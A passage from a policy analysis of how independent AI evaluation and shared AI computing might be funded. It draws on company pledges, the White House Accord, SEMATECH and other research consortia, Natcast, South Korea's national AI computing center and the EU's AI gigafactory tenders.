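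In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to its employees', and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Both companies would contribute in kind, by opening their systems for outsiders to evaluate.

Anthropic kept much of its promise within about a month. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving a team from METR this kind of access. The six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

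The right to publish matters as much as access, because a company could otherwise suppress a bad finding. Under the terms announced on 15 October, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can insist on narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted text. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

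Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review. Experts told Reuters that a company limits its evaluators' independence by choosing them itself, however good their terms are.

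Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the condition that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. The company can provide desks, laptops and access, but it can't be the evaluator's main source of income, so someone else has to pay the salaries. A fund that collects money from many developers could do this, but a pledge of access doesn't create one.

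OpenAI has delivered less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of embedded evaluations. In a detailed blog review, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier promise. Mowshowitz read this as an apparent retreat to the weaker commitment, but hoped that the first phase would lead to the stronger one. Two and a half months is a short time to judge by, but a company with two overlapping pledges can choose which one to be measured against.

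The accord in question is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September. It is two pages long. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
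- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

None of this requires a signatory to pay for a facility that others can use. A company could satisfy all four layers with its own staff, its own directors and an auditor it selects. The closest thing to a shared activity is a promise to meet regularly and agree on standards. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have been the only signatories to announce outside evaluators since the signing.

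The threat behind the accord is also much weaker than the one the utilities faced. Trump called the commitments morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* concluded that the United States would stick with self-regulation. The signatories have little reason to fear that this president will impose a levy if they fall short, so most of the legal pressure has to come from Congress, the states and other countries.

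Some of the same companies are trying to design the standards themselves. In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body without government oversight, to open in late 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had first wanted federal oversight, Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They are reportedly modeling the body on FINRA, which privately polices American stockbrokers but answers to a federal regulator. If the new body opens before Congress acts, lawmakers may well start from its standards. The founders therefore have a reason to fund it even if nobody threatens them, and its standards deserve close scrutiny from everyone else.

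### The pledge to pay for electricity

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026 covers electricity, which data centres draw from the same grid as everyone else. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but Anthropic did not. According to ITPro's *Trump makes AI firms pay for power*, the signatories promised to "build, bring or buy" the new generation their data centres need and to pay for the upgrades required to deliver it. They also agreed to add capacity for the public where possible and to work with grid operators so that their backup generators could help local people during blackouts.

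The companies had a strong interest of their own here, because they can't run a data centre without electricity and some communities had already rejected projects over worries about power prices.

A White House official told Politico that the pledge was "in a sense, formalizing" practices the companies had already been moving towards. The official was defending the agreement, but the remark also points to the best objection to it, which is that the pledge adds little if the companies would have paid anyway. Jon Gordon of Advanced Energy United, an industry group, raised a different problem, telling Reuters that new power plants take time to build and that having technology companies pay for them doesn't make them open sooner.

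The companies agreed to pay for new supply and grid upgrades whether or not they use the electricity, and that term could still make a difference. A company whose plans shrink would normally be tempted to walk away and leave other customers to pay for equipment built for it. The pledge alone can't prevent this. But the companies also promised to negotiate new rate structures, and a utility that puts the term into a binding contract or tariff can collect the money long after the pledge was signed. Such contracts would be better evidence of delivery than the pledge.

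### Speed, flexibility and the risk of replacing a law

The best argument for pledges is that companies can act on them quickly. METR had staff inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's commitment, while New York's frontier AI law won't take effect until January 2027. Companies can also correct a bad design without waiting for a legislature. In September it would have been hard to write a sensible law on what an embedded evaluator may publish, because companies and evaluators hadn't yet agreed on it. Lawmakers can now copy or reject Anthropic's rules on redactions if they decide to require evaluators.

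A pledge can test measures that may later become law. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the accord leaves open the possibility of legislating its measures. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, instead welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation, although he thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The accord's supporters can therefore disagree about what should follow it.

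EPRI's history is a warning to those who want a law. The institute was good enough to persuade Congress to drop the tax, and it did useful work for two decades. But when its members cut their payments in the 1990s, no compulsory charge existed to make up the difference. An AI pledge that works well for a few years could also leave governments without a compulsory charge to fall back on, especially if the companies' incentives change once one of them pulls ahead.

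The federal agency might not have done better. Between 1995 and 1998 the US Department of Energy's funding for electricity research fell by about 30% after inflation, mainly because Congress was trying to cut federal spending. The large state programmes that GAO reviewed also shrank by 30% between 1993 and 1996. A tax reserved for research, as Magnuson and Hollings had proposed, might have held up better than money that depended on yearly budgets, but it would have faced pressure from the same utilities that were cutting costs.

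## Matched subsidies in the semiconductor consortia

A government can offer to cover a share of a joint facility's costs, usually for a set number of years, instead of threatening firms with a law. The firms form a body to run the facility, agree on a formula for their dues and sit on the board that chooses the research. They also lend it engineers, who later take what they learned back to their employers. Members get the results earlier or more cheaply than other companies. When the public money runs out, they have to decide whether the facility is worth its full cost to them.

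Chipmakers in Japan and the United States have tried this on a large scale.

### Japan's research consortia

The best-known Japanese example is a group of joint projects from the late 1970s on very-large-scale integrated circuits (VLSI), chips that hold a very large number of components. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) reports that many people in Japan and the United States believed these projects had greatly advanced Japanese chipmakers' technology, although it also mentions a revisionist account. The projects' reputation helped inspire the American version.

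Japanese chipmakers might have caught up without the VLSI projects, so a comparison across many consortia is more informative than one success story. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, were the first to make this comparison with a large sample of firm-level data, covering 145 government-sponsored consortia. Firms that frequently took part spent more on research and got more out of it, even after they allowed for the possibility that productive firms join more consortia. Part of the gain came from knowledge passing between members.

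The size of the effect is uncertain. In a supplement to the 1998 version of the paper, Branstetter and Sakakibara estimated how participation affected a firm's yearly patent applications, holding its research spending constant. The coefficient was 0.012 in one statistical model and 0.093, nearly eight times as large, in another.

In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, the same economists tracked members' patents in the technologies each consortium worked on, before, during and after they took part. Consortia did better when members' research was more likely to spill over to one another and when the work was basic research. They did somewhat worse when members competed for the same customers. Frontier AI developers meet only some of the conditions for success, since methods for testing models spread easily and are fairly basic, but the developers are direct rivals.

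### SEMATECH

American chipmakers lost a lot of market share to Japanese companies in the early 1980s. In 1987 the Defense Science Board warned in a report that the decline could become a national security problem. That year American companies set up a research consortium called SEMATECH, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology. It had 14 members by 1988, including Intel, IBM, Motorola, Texas Instruments and AT&T. The Defense Department could match the members' contributions with up to $100 million a year for an initial five years. It paid just under half of SEMATECH's yearly budget of about $200 million.

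Each member owed 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, according to Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*. These limits made membership relatively expensive for small firms and cheap for very large ones:

| Yearly semiconductor sales | Dues | Dues as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |
| $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
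| $1.5 billion | $15 million | 1% |
| $5 billion | $15 million | 0.3% |

Executives at smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more. About 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were on loan from members, and they spent 6 to 30 months at its plant in Austin, Texas. Lending engineers was probably worthwhile for the firms that could manage it, since several executives told congressional auditors that SEMATECH's technology spread most easily through personal contact.

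At first SEMATECH gave its members a large advantage. Manufacturers that developed equipment with its help couldn't sell that equipment to non-members for a year, and only members could license its knowledge for the first two years. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly to the sales restriction, and SEMATECH suspended it in late 1991. SEMATECH also dropped the exclusive licences, but members could still get new equipment six to nine months before others.

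SEMATECH originally planned to run a pilot factory where members could improve their manufacturing processes, but by about 1990 it was moving towards grants for chipmakers' equipment suppliers. In 1991 it put about $130 million of its $233 million budget into projects with these suppliers, compared with less than $30 million in 1989. A good argument for this change was that American chipmakers needed strong suppliers. But better equipment would eventually reach non-members too, and the suppliers' association had a seat on SEMATECH's board.

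LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. In early 1994 the press reported that AT&T's chip business had given the required two years' notice of its option to leave. All the companies that left complained that SEMATECH had strayed from developing processes for more advanced chips and was giving money to equipment companies instead. Members also had less to lose by leaving than before, because a former member could now buy the same equipment after a fairly short wait.

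Most members stayed, and in mid-1994 SEMATECH announced it would give up its federal subsidy. Irwin and Klenow cite reports of an unwritten understanding from 1987 that the government would stop paying after ten years if SEMATECH succeeded. According to Flamm and Wang, federal funding ended by mutual agreement in fiscal 1996, and members then contributed more than they had during the subsidised years.

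SEMATECH also let in foreign companies. It had turned away a Japanese-owned applicant in 1988, but in 1995 it decided to work with foreign chipmakers on technology for larger silicon wafers, the discs from which chips are cut. In 1999 it reorganised as International SEMATECH, and by the time Flamm and Wang were writing, it had eight American and five foreign members. That is a good record of retention, but the consortium was now also helping the foreign competitors it had been founded to help American companies compete against.

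### How the subsidy affected members' own research

Irwin and Klenow estimated what SEMATECH's members would have spent on research without it. They compared members with non-members, using the accounts of 71 American semiconductor firms from 1970 to 1993 (689 yearly observations). They adjusted for each firm's usual level of research, its spending the year before, its age and industry-wide conditions each year.

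On average, non-members' research spending rose from 7.4% of sales before 1988 to 11.3% afterwards, while members' rose only from 10.5% to 11.4%. After the adjustments, membership lowered research spending, including dues, by between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points of sales. Irwin and Klenow took 1.4 points as a rough middle value and applied it to the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, which gives a fall of about $300 million a year.

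The sample includes only six of the 14 members because the others, such as IBM, weren't mainly semiconductor companies or weren't in the data. The method also can't detect effects SEMATECH had on members and non-members alike. Flamm and Wang call the estimated effect small and only marginally significant. This seems a little harsh, since the four main estimates are between 2.7 and 3.8 standard errors from zero.

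Irwin and Klenow thought the likeliest explanation was that members had stopped duplicating one another's work. In their model, the useful research available to a member is

R = own research + (1 + λ)θ × total dues

where λ is the government's match, equal to 1 if it pays a dollar for every dollar of dues. The term θ is how useful a dollar of SEMATECH's research is to the member, compared with a dollar spent in its own laboratory. If 14 equal members each pay 1% of their sales and the government doubles the total, each can draw on a pool worth 28% of its own sales. It can then cut its own research by 28θ% of sales without losing anything. After it has paid its 1% in dues, its total research spending is lower by

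(28θ − 1)% of sales

A 1.4-point fall requires a θ of only about 0.086. SEMATECH's research could therefore save members a lot of money even if a dollar of it was worth less to them than nine cents of their own.

The same value of θ suggests that fixed dues mattered more than the match. Even with the government's dollar added, an extra voluntary dollar would have brought a member only about 17 cents' worth of useful research, so a one-for-one match would have failed here as it did in the contribution game. But a company that refused to pay its dues lost its membership, which was worth $2.40 for every dollar of dues. Without the match, membership would have been worth $1.20 per dollar with 14 equal members, or 94 cents with 11, so an average member would have come close to breaking even. These figures are rough and depend on assuming that members were identical and that the entire fall in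 spending came from sharing.

Spending may also have fallen because members stopped paying for research that taxpayers now covered. If each dollar of the government's $100 million replaced a private dollar, that would explain a third of the estimated fall. But for the full period from 1970, one of Irwin and Klenow's regressions gives a 95% confidence range for the fall of roughly $70 million to $470 million a year. If the true figure was near the low end, this replacement could explain the whole fall.

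The companies' own answers are inconclusive. Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 current and former members how SEMATECH had affected their total research spending, and five replied. Three reported no effect, and two said they had been able to spend less because their research had become more efficient.

If the $300 million estimate is right, additionality was negative in dollar terms. The government added about $100 million a year while members cut their spending by $300 million, so total spending on their research was about $200 million lower than it would otherwise have been. Members may still have learned as much or more if the money they saved had been paying for duplicate work. Developers' spending alone would also be a poor measure of additionality for an AI evaluation fund, because five companies that each build the same test could reasonably spend less if they built it once together.

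Irwin and Klenow argued that if SEMATECH mainly reduced duplication, the government had no reason to subsidise it, since the companies already had every incentive to pool their work. Flamm and Wang replied that in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms that jointly fund research with small spillovers can rationally do less of it, so a fall in research spending doesn't prove that the firms were sharing results. They also argued that even research whose results don't leak to rivals can benefit society more than it benefits the firm that pays for it, which may justify a subsidy.

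*Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (Link, Teece and Finan, 1996) calculated the private rate of return to SEMATECH's members on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. Flamm and Wang point out that the companies had never tracked these benefits consistently, so the figures the companies gave were somewhat suspect. When a company declined to give a figure, the study counted its benefit as zero, which probably made the calculated return too low. Intel estimated that SEMATECH had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, for an annual investment of about $17 million.

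Large private returns are consistent with a fall in research spending, because a member that gets the same knowledge for less money makes more profit. Irwin and Klenow found that membership raised profits by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points of sales, compared with non-members. The gain was smaller when they measured profits against assets, and they could draw no conclusion about productivity. Flamm and Wang also describe a study of share prices by John Horrigan, which found that investors reacted well to SEMATECH's technical announcements when a member both made chips and used them in its own products, as IBM did, but hardly reacted when a member mainly made chips. There was some sign that non-members gained too, which would support covering part of the cost from taxes.

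### Natcast and the government's exit

The American government attempted something much larger after the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided $11 billion for semiconductor research. Congress required the Commerce Department to set up a National Semiconductor Technology Center as a consortium of public and private members. The department chose a new non-profit, Natcast, to run it and awarded Natcast $7.4 billion in agreements signed between November 2023 and January 2025, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). Natcast registered 200 companies and academic institutions as members. Paying members would be able to use its research facilities, apply for funding and take part in joint research.

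In August 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (2025), wrote to Natcast's chief executive that their agreement was void. He argued that a federal agency can't create a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically authorises it, and that the CHIPS Act didn't. He also objected that most of Natcast's executives had held positions in the department or on its advisory committee under President Biden.

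Natcast's founders had reason to think the arrangement was legal. The Justice Department had informally suggested to the Biden administration that it was, according to *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025). Under President Trump, the department concluded that the reasoning behind its earlier advice was flawed. Former officials and trustees told Zhang that Natcast's work had run into major delays from the start of the new administration, well before Lutnick's letter.

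Natcast laid off all its employees and closed in September. The government recovered most of the money it had paid out, but $64.1 million had already been spent on costs such as leases. GAO estimated that at least two years of planning time were lost.

Natcast had tried to protect itself against this. The final agreement, signed four days before Trump's inauguration, made Natcast the centre's operator for ten years. It required the department to pay every year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones, and it left out the usual clause that lets the government end a contract for convenience, meaning without showing that the other side did anything wrong. Lutnick avoided these terms by treating the whole agreement as invalid.

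A more conventional contract did no better. The department had awarded $285 million to the non-profit Semiconductor Research Corporation for an institute that would build virtual replicas of chip production lines. More than 100 companies and academic institutions had joined the institute. In December 2025 the department terminated the award for convenience, and the institute closed two months later.

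Natcast and SEMATECH differed partly in who paid for them. Virtually all of Natcast's funding was federal, according to Lutnick, while SEMATECH's members had paid about half from the start. Natcast's members had little chance of replacing $7.4 billion at short notice, and most of what they would have been paying for didn't exist yet. Imec, a Belgian semiconductor research centre that some of Natcast's supporters took as a model, also began with only government money, in 1984. Zhang reported that industry provided 75% of its budget by 2024, but Imec had by then been operating for 40 years.

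The department published a new charter for the technology centre in April 2026 and plans to run the centre directly. A month later, officials told GAO they had not yet engaged with the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all of which the charter lists as members. GAO found that the department had cancelled a total of about $7.8 billion in semiconductor research awards. It recommended a detailed plan and timeline for the centre, and the department agreed.

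Much of the new money is going to individual companies. In July 2026 the Department of Commerce announced letters of intent to provide $874 million to seven firms in return for minority stakes. In November it finalised an award of up to $38 million to another firm, Diraq, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026). Such awards may fund useful research, but they don't in themselves give anyone else a facility to use.

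The cancellation may also make firms harder to recruit next time. A former Commerce official told Zhang that companies had put in several years of work "only to have it go away", and that many would probably decide not to engage again. In the contribution game, a developer needed a match of 1.5 units for each unit it paid. If it has to pay first and thinks the government has only a 60% chance of keeping its promise, it needs 2.5.

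### Why SEMATECH's members stayed

Private returns are the most convincing explanation. In *Sematech: Purpose and Performance*, Irwin and Klenow suggested that if members were saving money by sharing research, they might want to replace any funding the government withdrew. Members raised their contributions after 1996, which fits that prediction. But some of the companies that valued the research least had probably left by then, so the same dues might not have been worthwhile for the whole industry.

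Members also cared who set the agenda. The companies that left objected to the new research programme, and large firms reportedly had more say over it than small ones. This is a problem for a government that wants a consortium to benefit everyone, because the grants to equipment makers probably did more for non-members than the original factory work, but they also drove members away. If frontier developers controlled a shared AI safety facility, they might likewise favour tests that help them release products over research that mainly protects the public.

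The planned end to the subsidy probably helped too. SEMATECH announced its decision about two years before the federal money stopped, which gave members time to adjust their budgets and find foreign partners. In the contribution game, a known final year can make cooperation break down, but only the government was leaving SEMATECH, and members could still exclude a company that stopped paying.

SEMATECH was also lucky in its timing. A weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and the growing importance of microprocessors all helped American chipmakers recover at about the same time, so members were deciding whether to replace the government's money when their industry was doing well. Losing the subsidy during a slump would be a much harder test of whether members will pay.

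## Co-investment in shared AI computing clusters

In a co-investment scheme, public and private partners each pay part of a shared computing cluster's cost and agree by contract how to divide the computing time, the revenue and any losses. A cluster needs far more money at the start than SEMATECH, whose members paid yearly dues in return for research. It also becomes outdated within a few years, but its operators can sell some of the computing time. Governments have therefore looked for private partners to invest.

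South Korea offered companies such a contract twice in 2025, and no company bid either time. The European Union opened a much larger scheme in July 2026 and has since postponed its deadlines.

### The yearly cost of a cluster

Suppose an operator borrows P to buy a cluster that will last n years, at an interest rate of r. To pay off the loan in equal yearly instalments, it has to pay

P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

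each year. A $1 billion cluster with a five-year life, financed at 8%, therefore needs about $250 million a year before power and staff. If better chips make it obsolete after four years, the figure rises to about $302 million.

Electricity costs much less than this. South Korea's national centre will start with 40 megawatts of power capacity, according to Herald Business' *National AI computing center to break ground in Haenam on Monday*. At an assumed price of 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, using all of it around the clock would cost about $35 million a year.

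A company that makes a one-off contribution of $1 billion to a shared cluster pays for one generation of machines, and somebody else has to pay to keep the facility running. An endowment that bought a new $1 billion cluster every five years indefinitely would have to start with about $3.1 billion if it earned 8% a year, or $5.6 billion if it earned 4%, and neither sum would cover power or staff.

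Falling chip prices help with this only up to a point. If the price of a given amount of computing power fell by 30% a year, an operator could replace the cluster's original capacity after five years for about $170 million. That may be enough for researchers who work on small models, but those who want to study models like those companies are selling by then will need a much more powerful machine, which could easily cost another $1 billion.

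### What the contract has to settle

Suppose power, staff and the building bring the yearly cost of the $1 billion cluster to $300 million. The operator sets a price that would cover this if it sold every hour of computing time, but it sells only 80% of the hours and loses $60 million.

The contract determines who bears the loss. If the partners own the cluster through a joint company and the government holds 30% of the shares, the government loses $18 million. If the government is only a customer that has agreed to buy a fixed number of hours, the private owners lose the whole $60 million. The government could also promise to buy any unsold hours, but taxpayers would then bear the loss and the operator would have little reason to look for customers.

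The partners also have to agree on when each can use its share of computing hours. A team training a large model needs thousands of processors at the same time, perhaps for weeks, and can't do much with the same number of hours scattered across a year. If a contract promises public researchers 20% of the hours but gives commercial customers priority, the researchers may get much less than 20% of the value.

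The co-investment agreement needs a separate clause for power and staff costs. If the public partner helps to pay only for hardware, the operator may not be able to afford to run the machines, and it will then be tempted to sell computing time reserved for researchers to paying customers.

Finally, the contract has to specify what happens if a partner leaves or the venture fails. Under a buy-back clause, also called a put option, one partner can make the others buy its shares on terms fixed in advance. South Korea's government asked for such a clause, which protects the partner that holds the option by moving its risk onto the others.

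### South Korea's National AI Computing Center

The Ministry of Science and ICT presented its plan for the centre in February 2025. The public and private sides would each invest 200 billion won in a joint company, with the private side holding 49% of the shares, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Beyond China DeepSeek... AI Computing Center to Open in 2027*. The project would cost up to 2.5 trillion won, or roughly $1.8 billion. The ministry also wanted half of the AI chips to be Korean-made by 2030.

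No company had bid when the tender closed on 30 May, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Project Fails to Attract Bidders in First Tender*. The ministry reopened the tender on the same terms from 2 to 13 June, and again nobody bid.

Companies objected to how the plan divided money and risk, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row*. The government capped its investment at 200 billion won, about 8% of the maximum cost, and expected private partners to cover the rest while holding only a minority stake. If the joint company was wound up, the partners also had to buy the government's shares, with interest. An industry insider told the newspaper that companies were being asked for joint guarantees or liability for damages on a project unlikely to make much profit.

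The buy-back clause alone could have been very expensive. If the company had failed after five years with nothing left to sell, and interest was 5% a year, the private partners would have borne the entire loss, though they owned less than half of the shares. They would have lost the 200 billion won they had put in and owed the government another 255 billion for its shares.

The ministry changed most of these terms in September, as The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%* reported. It cut the public stake to less than 30%, removed the buy-back clause and dropped the requirement for Korean chips. Two state-backed banks would hold preferred shares, which kept some protection for the public side because preferred shareholders are usually repaid before ordinary ones. The private partners could decide what services to sell and at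 what price. The government also promised to favour the centre in its own AI projects. This would help to fill the centre's capacity at first, but it is a weaker commitment than a contract to buy a fixed number of hours.

Only one consortium applied. The ministry confirmed the group, led by the IT services company Samsung SDS, as the operator in May 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project*. The other members include Samsung Electronics, the construction company Samsung C&T, the internet companies Naver Cloud and Kakao, the telecoms company KT and the provincial government. The public side is investing 116 billion won (29%) and the consortium 284 billion won (71%).

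The ministry made all the changes at once and added a good deal of financial help, so it is hard to tell which change persuaded Samsung SDS to bid. The new terms offered up to 2.5 trillion won in policy loans and raised the tax credit for such investments from 1–10% to 15–25%. If half of the project's 2.5 trillion won cost qualified at the lowest new rate, the credit would be worth about 188 billion won, more than the public side's shares. The partners' combined 400 billion won covers 16% of the cost, and the joint company has to raise the rest. If most of that comes from policy loans, public lenders stand to lose a lot if the centre fails, even though the government owns less than a third of it.

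The partners began building the centre in August 2026 and plan to install 15,000 processors by 2028. Samsung SDS had based its bid on Nvidia's B200 chip, but the centre may use a newer one, Edaily reported. Leaving the choice open is sensible, since a contract that fixed the model in 2025 would mean opening the centre with chips several years old.

### The EU's AI gigafactories

The EU has chosen to be a customer of privately built AI data centres. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers, wants private consortia to build as many as seven AI gigafactories. Each would be a data centre with at least three to four times as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful existing public AI facility.

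Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the consortium pays to build and run the gigafactory. The EU and national governments buy computing time from it for five years at a price agreed in advance. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. One or more national governments must at least match the EU's contribution, so together they normally cover up to 34% of that spending. The consortium pays for everything else, including the building, power and staff.

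| | Medium gigafactory (up to four) | Large gigafactory (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum processors, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum processors, full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Further EU money, not yet guaranteed | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The processor counts are in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, so a consortium can use fewer chips if they are faster.

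To receive the full €100 million in the first phase, a medium gigafactory has to spend at least €588 million on equipment. Financed at 8% over five years, that equipment costs about €147 million a year. The EU and national governments together pay €40 million a year, or 27% of that cost. The share is below 34% because the consortium buys the equipment at the start but gets the public money in instalments. The consortium has to find another €107 million a year from other customers, plus the cost of the building, power and staff.

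The consortium therefore bears the risk of unsold capacity, but a guaranteed customer makes it easier to borrow. Payments start only when the gigafactory has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate, which must happen within 18 months of signing. This protects taxpayers from paying for a cluster that never opens, though it also favours companies that can wait to be paid.

The public share of computing time comes as a package of services. At a medium gigafactory, half of it initially goes to tools for developing and training models, and half to ready-made AI services for users such as small firms and public offices. If governments need a large block of processors at once to train a big model, the consortium only has to make its best efforts to provide one, by mutual agreement.

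Companies from eligible non-EU countries can join a consortium, but an EU-controlled entity must lead it. Orru (2025) reported in *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026* that OpenAI had expressed interest in taking part. A Public Governance Body must approve any substantial change in a gigafactory's ownership, finances or purpose.

Before the competition opened, EuroHPC JU told prospective bidders in written answers that a consortium would have to complete every phase that received funding, and that failing to do so would probably lead to penalties or termination. Governments have more freedom to withdraw, because only about €2 billion of a possible €10 billion in public money is firm. The EU's half of the remaining €8 billion depends on its budget for 2028 onwards, which its members have yet to agree.

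| | South Korea, first terms | South Korea, revised terms | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ownership | 51% | 29% | None |
| Public money | 200 billion won in shares | 116 billion won in shares, plus loans and tax credits | Purchases of computing time |
| Who loses if capacity goes unsold | Shareholders, but private partners must buy out the government if the company is wound up | Shareholders | The consortium |
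| Who pays for power and staff | The joint company | The joint company | The consortium |
| Exit terms | Buy-back of the public stake, with interest | No buy-back clause | The consortium must complete funded phases |

By early December 2026, EuroHPC JU had not awarded any contracts. In late October, the European Commission had moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) cited sources who said nobody had yet bid. This is weaker evidence of a lack of interest than the Korean result, because bidders still had three weeks left and companies often submit complicated bids at the last moment.

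EuroHPC JU then extended the deadline for medium gigafactories to 4 February 2027 so that national governments could finish their budget procedures and commit their money, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) page. Bidders for large gigafactories were given until 30 December so that they had more time to prepare, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027.

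Some companies are preparing bids. Spain's consortium includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. In the Czech Republic, the infrastructure company České Radiokomunikace has signed agreements with Multiverse and the German firm Polarise, which together want tens of megawatts of capacity. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the Czech bid, complained in Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* that another unexpected delay did not look very professional. The article also noted that the Commission had originally wanted to invest €20 billion, twice the public money now on offer.

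Some EU governments had still not committed their money more than three months after the competition opened. Unreliable timing may be almost as bad as unfavourable contract terms for a company that must order chips and reserve electricity long in advance.

### Donations and state funding in the United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) depends more on gifts. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024 to give researchers access to computing time, data, models and software from government and companies. The private partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. NSF reported that by 2026 the pilot had more than 25 private partners and had supported over 800 research projects.

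In-kind contributions solve part of the replacement problem. When a company donates time on its own cloud, it also maintains the machines and replaces them when they become outdated, so NSF doesn't have to raise another $1 billion every five years. But NAIRR then depends on the company to donate again each time a donation runs out.

Donating computing time also tends to cost a company least when researchers need it least. An hour on an otherwise idle processor costs the donor little more than the electricity, but when processors are scarce, the donor gives up revenue from a paying customer. A shortage could therefore reduce donations just as it makes computing time too expensive for universities to buy.

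The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is turning it into a permanent programme. In 2026 NSF announced an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will run NAIRR's website, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply computing time. This work is necessary, and industry donors are unlikely to want to pay for it. The centre still needs other organisations to supply the machines.

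The CREATE AI Act, a proposed federal law, would give NAIRR a firmer legal basis, making it harder to abolish. The act would allow NAIRR to rely on private donations but doesn't specify a level of public funding, so Congress could comply with the law and still give NAIRR very little money. NSF's recent history makes this a concern. Government Executive noted that the agency began terminating grants on a large scale in April 2025, including some for research on detecting deepfakes.

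California plans to build a public cluster called CalCompute. Under the state's frontier AI law, it is meant to advance safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable AI, partly by widening access to computing power. The law describes a fully owned and hosted cloud platform with staff to run it, so California would take on the replacement costs that the EU leaves to its consortia.

A state-appointed group must submit a framework for CalCompute to the legislature by 1 January 2027, including an analysis of what it would cost to build and maintain. However, even these planning provisions take effect only once the legislature appropriates money for them.

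New York's Empire AI combines money from the state, universities and philanthropists. Its members are universities and research institutes that share a computing centre at the University at Buffalo. These members have a stronger reason to keep paying than NAIRR's donors do, because their own researchers use the machines. In the contribution game, this means each member keeps more of the benefit from what it pays. Philanthropists are less certain to fund the second generation of machines, since they often prefer to found something new.

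Frontier developers can stay out of all these schemes, and many investors in the Korean and European ones are telecoms, cloud and construction companies that hope to make money by building the cluster or selling its services. Co-investment can therefore pay for clusters, but it is a poor way to make the companies with the most advanced models share the cost.

### Chip suppliers, commercial users and safety research

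One objection to subsidised clusters is that they mainly enrich chip suppliers, and the EU's own figures give this some support. The Commission expects total investment of €30 billion or more, but the seven gigafactories would have to spend about €29 billion on computing equipment alone to receive the full €10 billion in public money. Either total investment will be well above €30 billion or governments will pay less than €10 billion, but equipment suppliers will receive a very large share in both cases.

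Most of the chips will come from abroad. The EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, acknowledged in December 2025 that Europe couldn't yet develop and make such chips. The Commission has since signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to ensure consortia can get hardware, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

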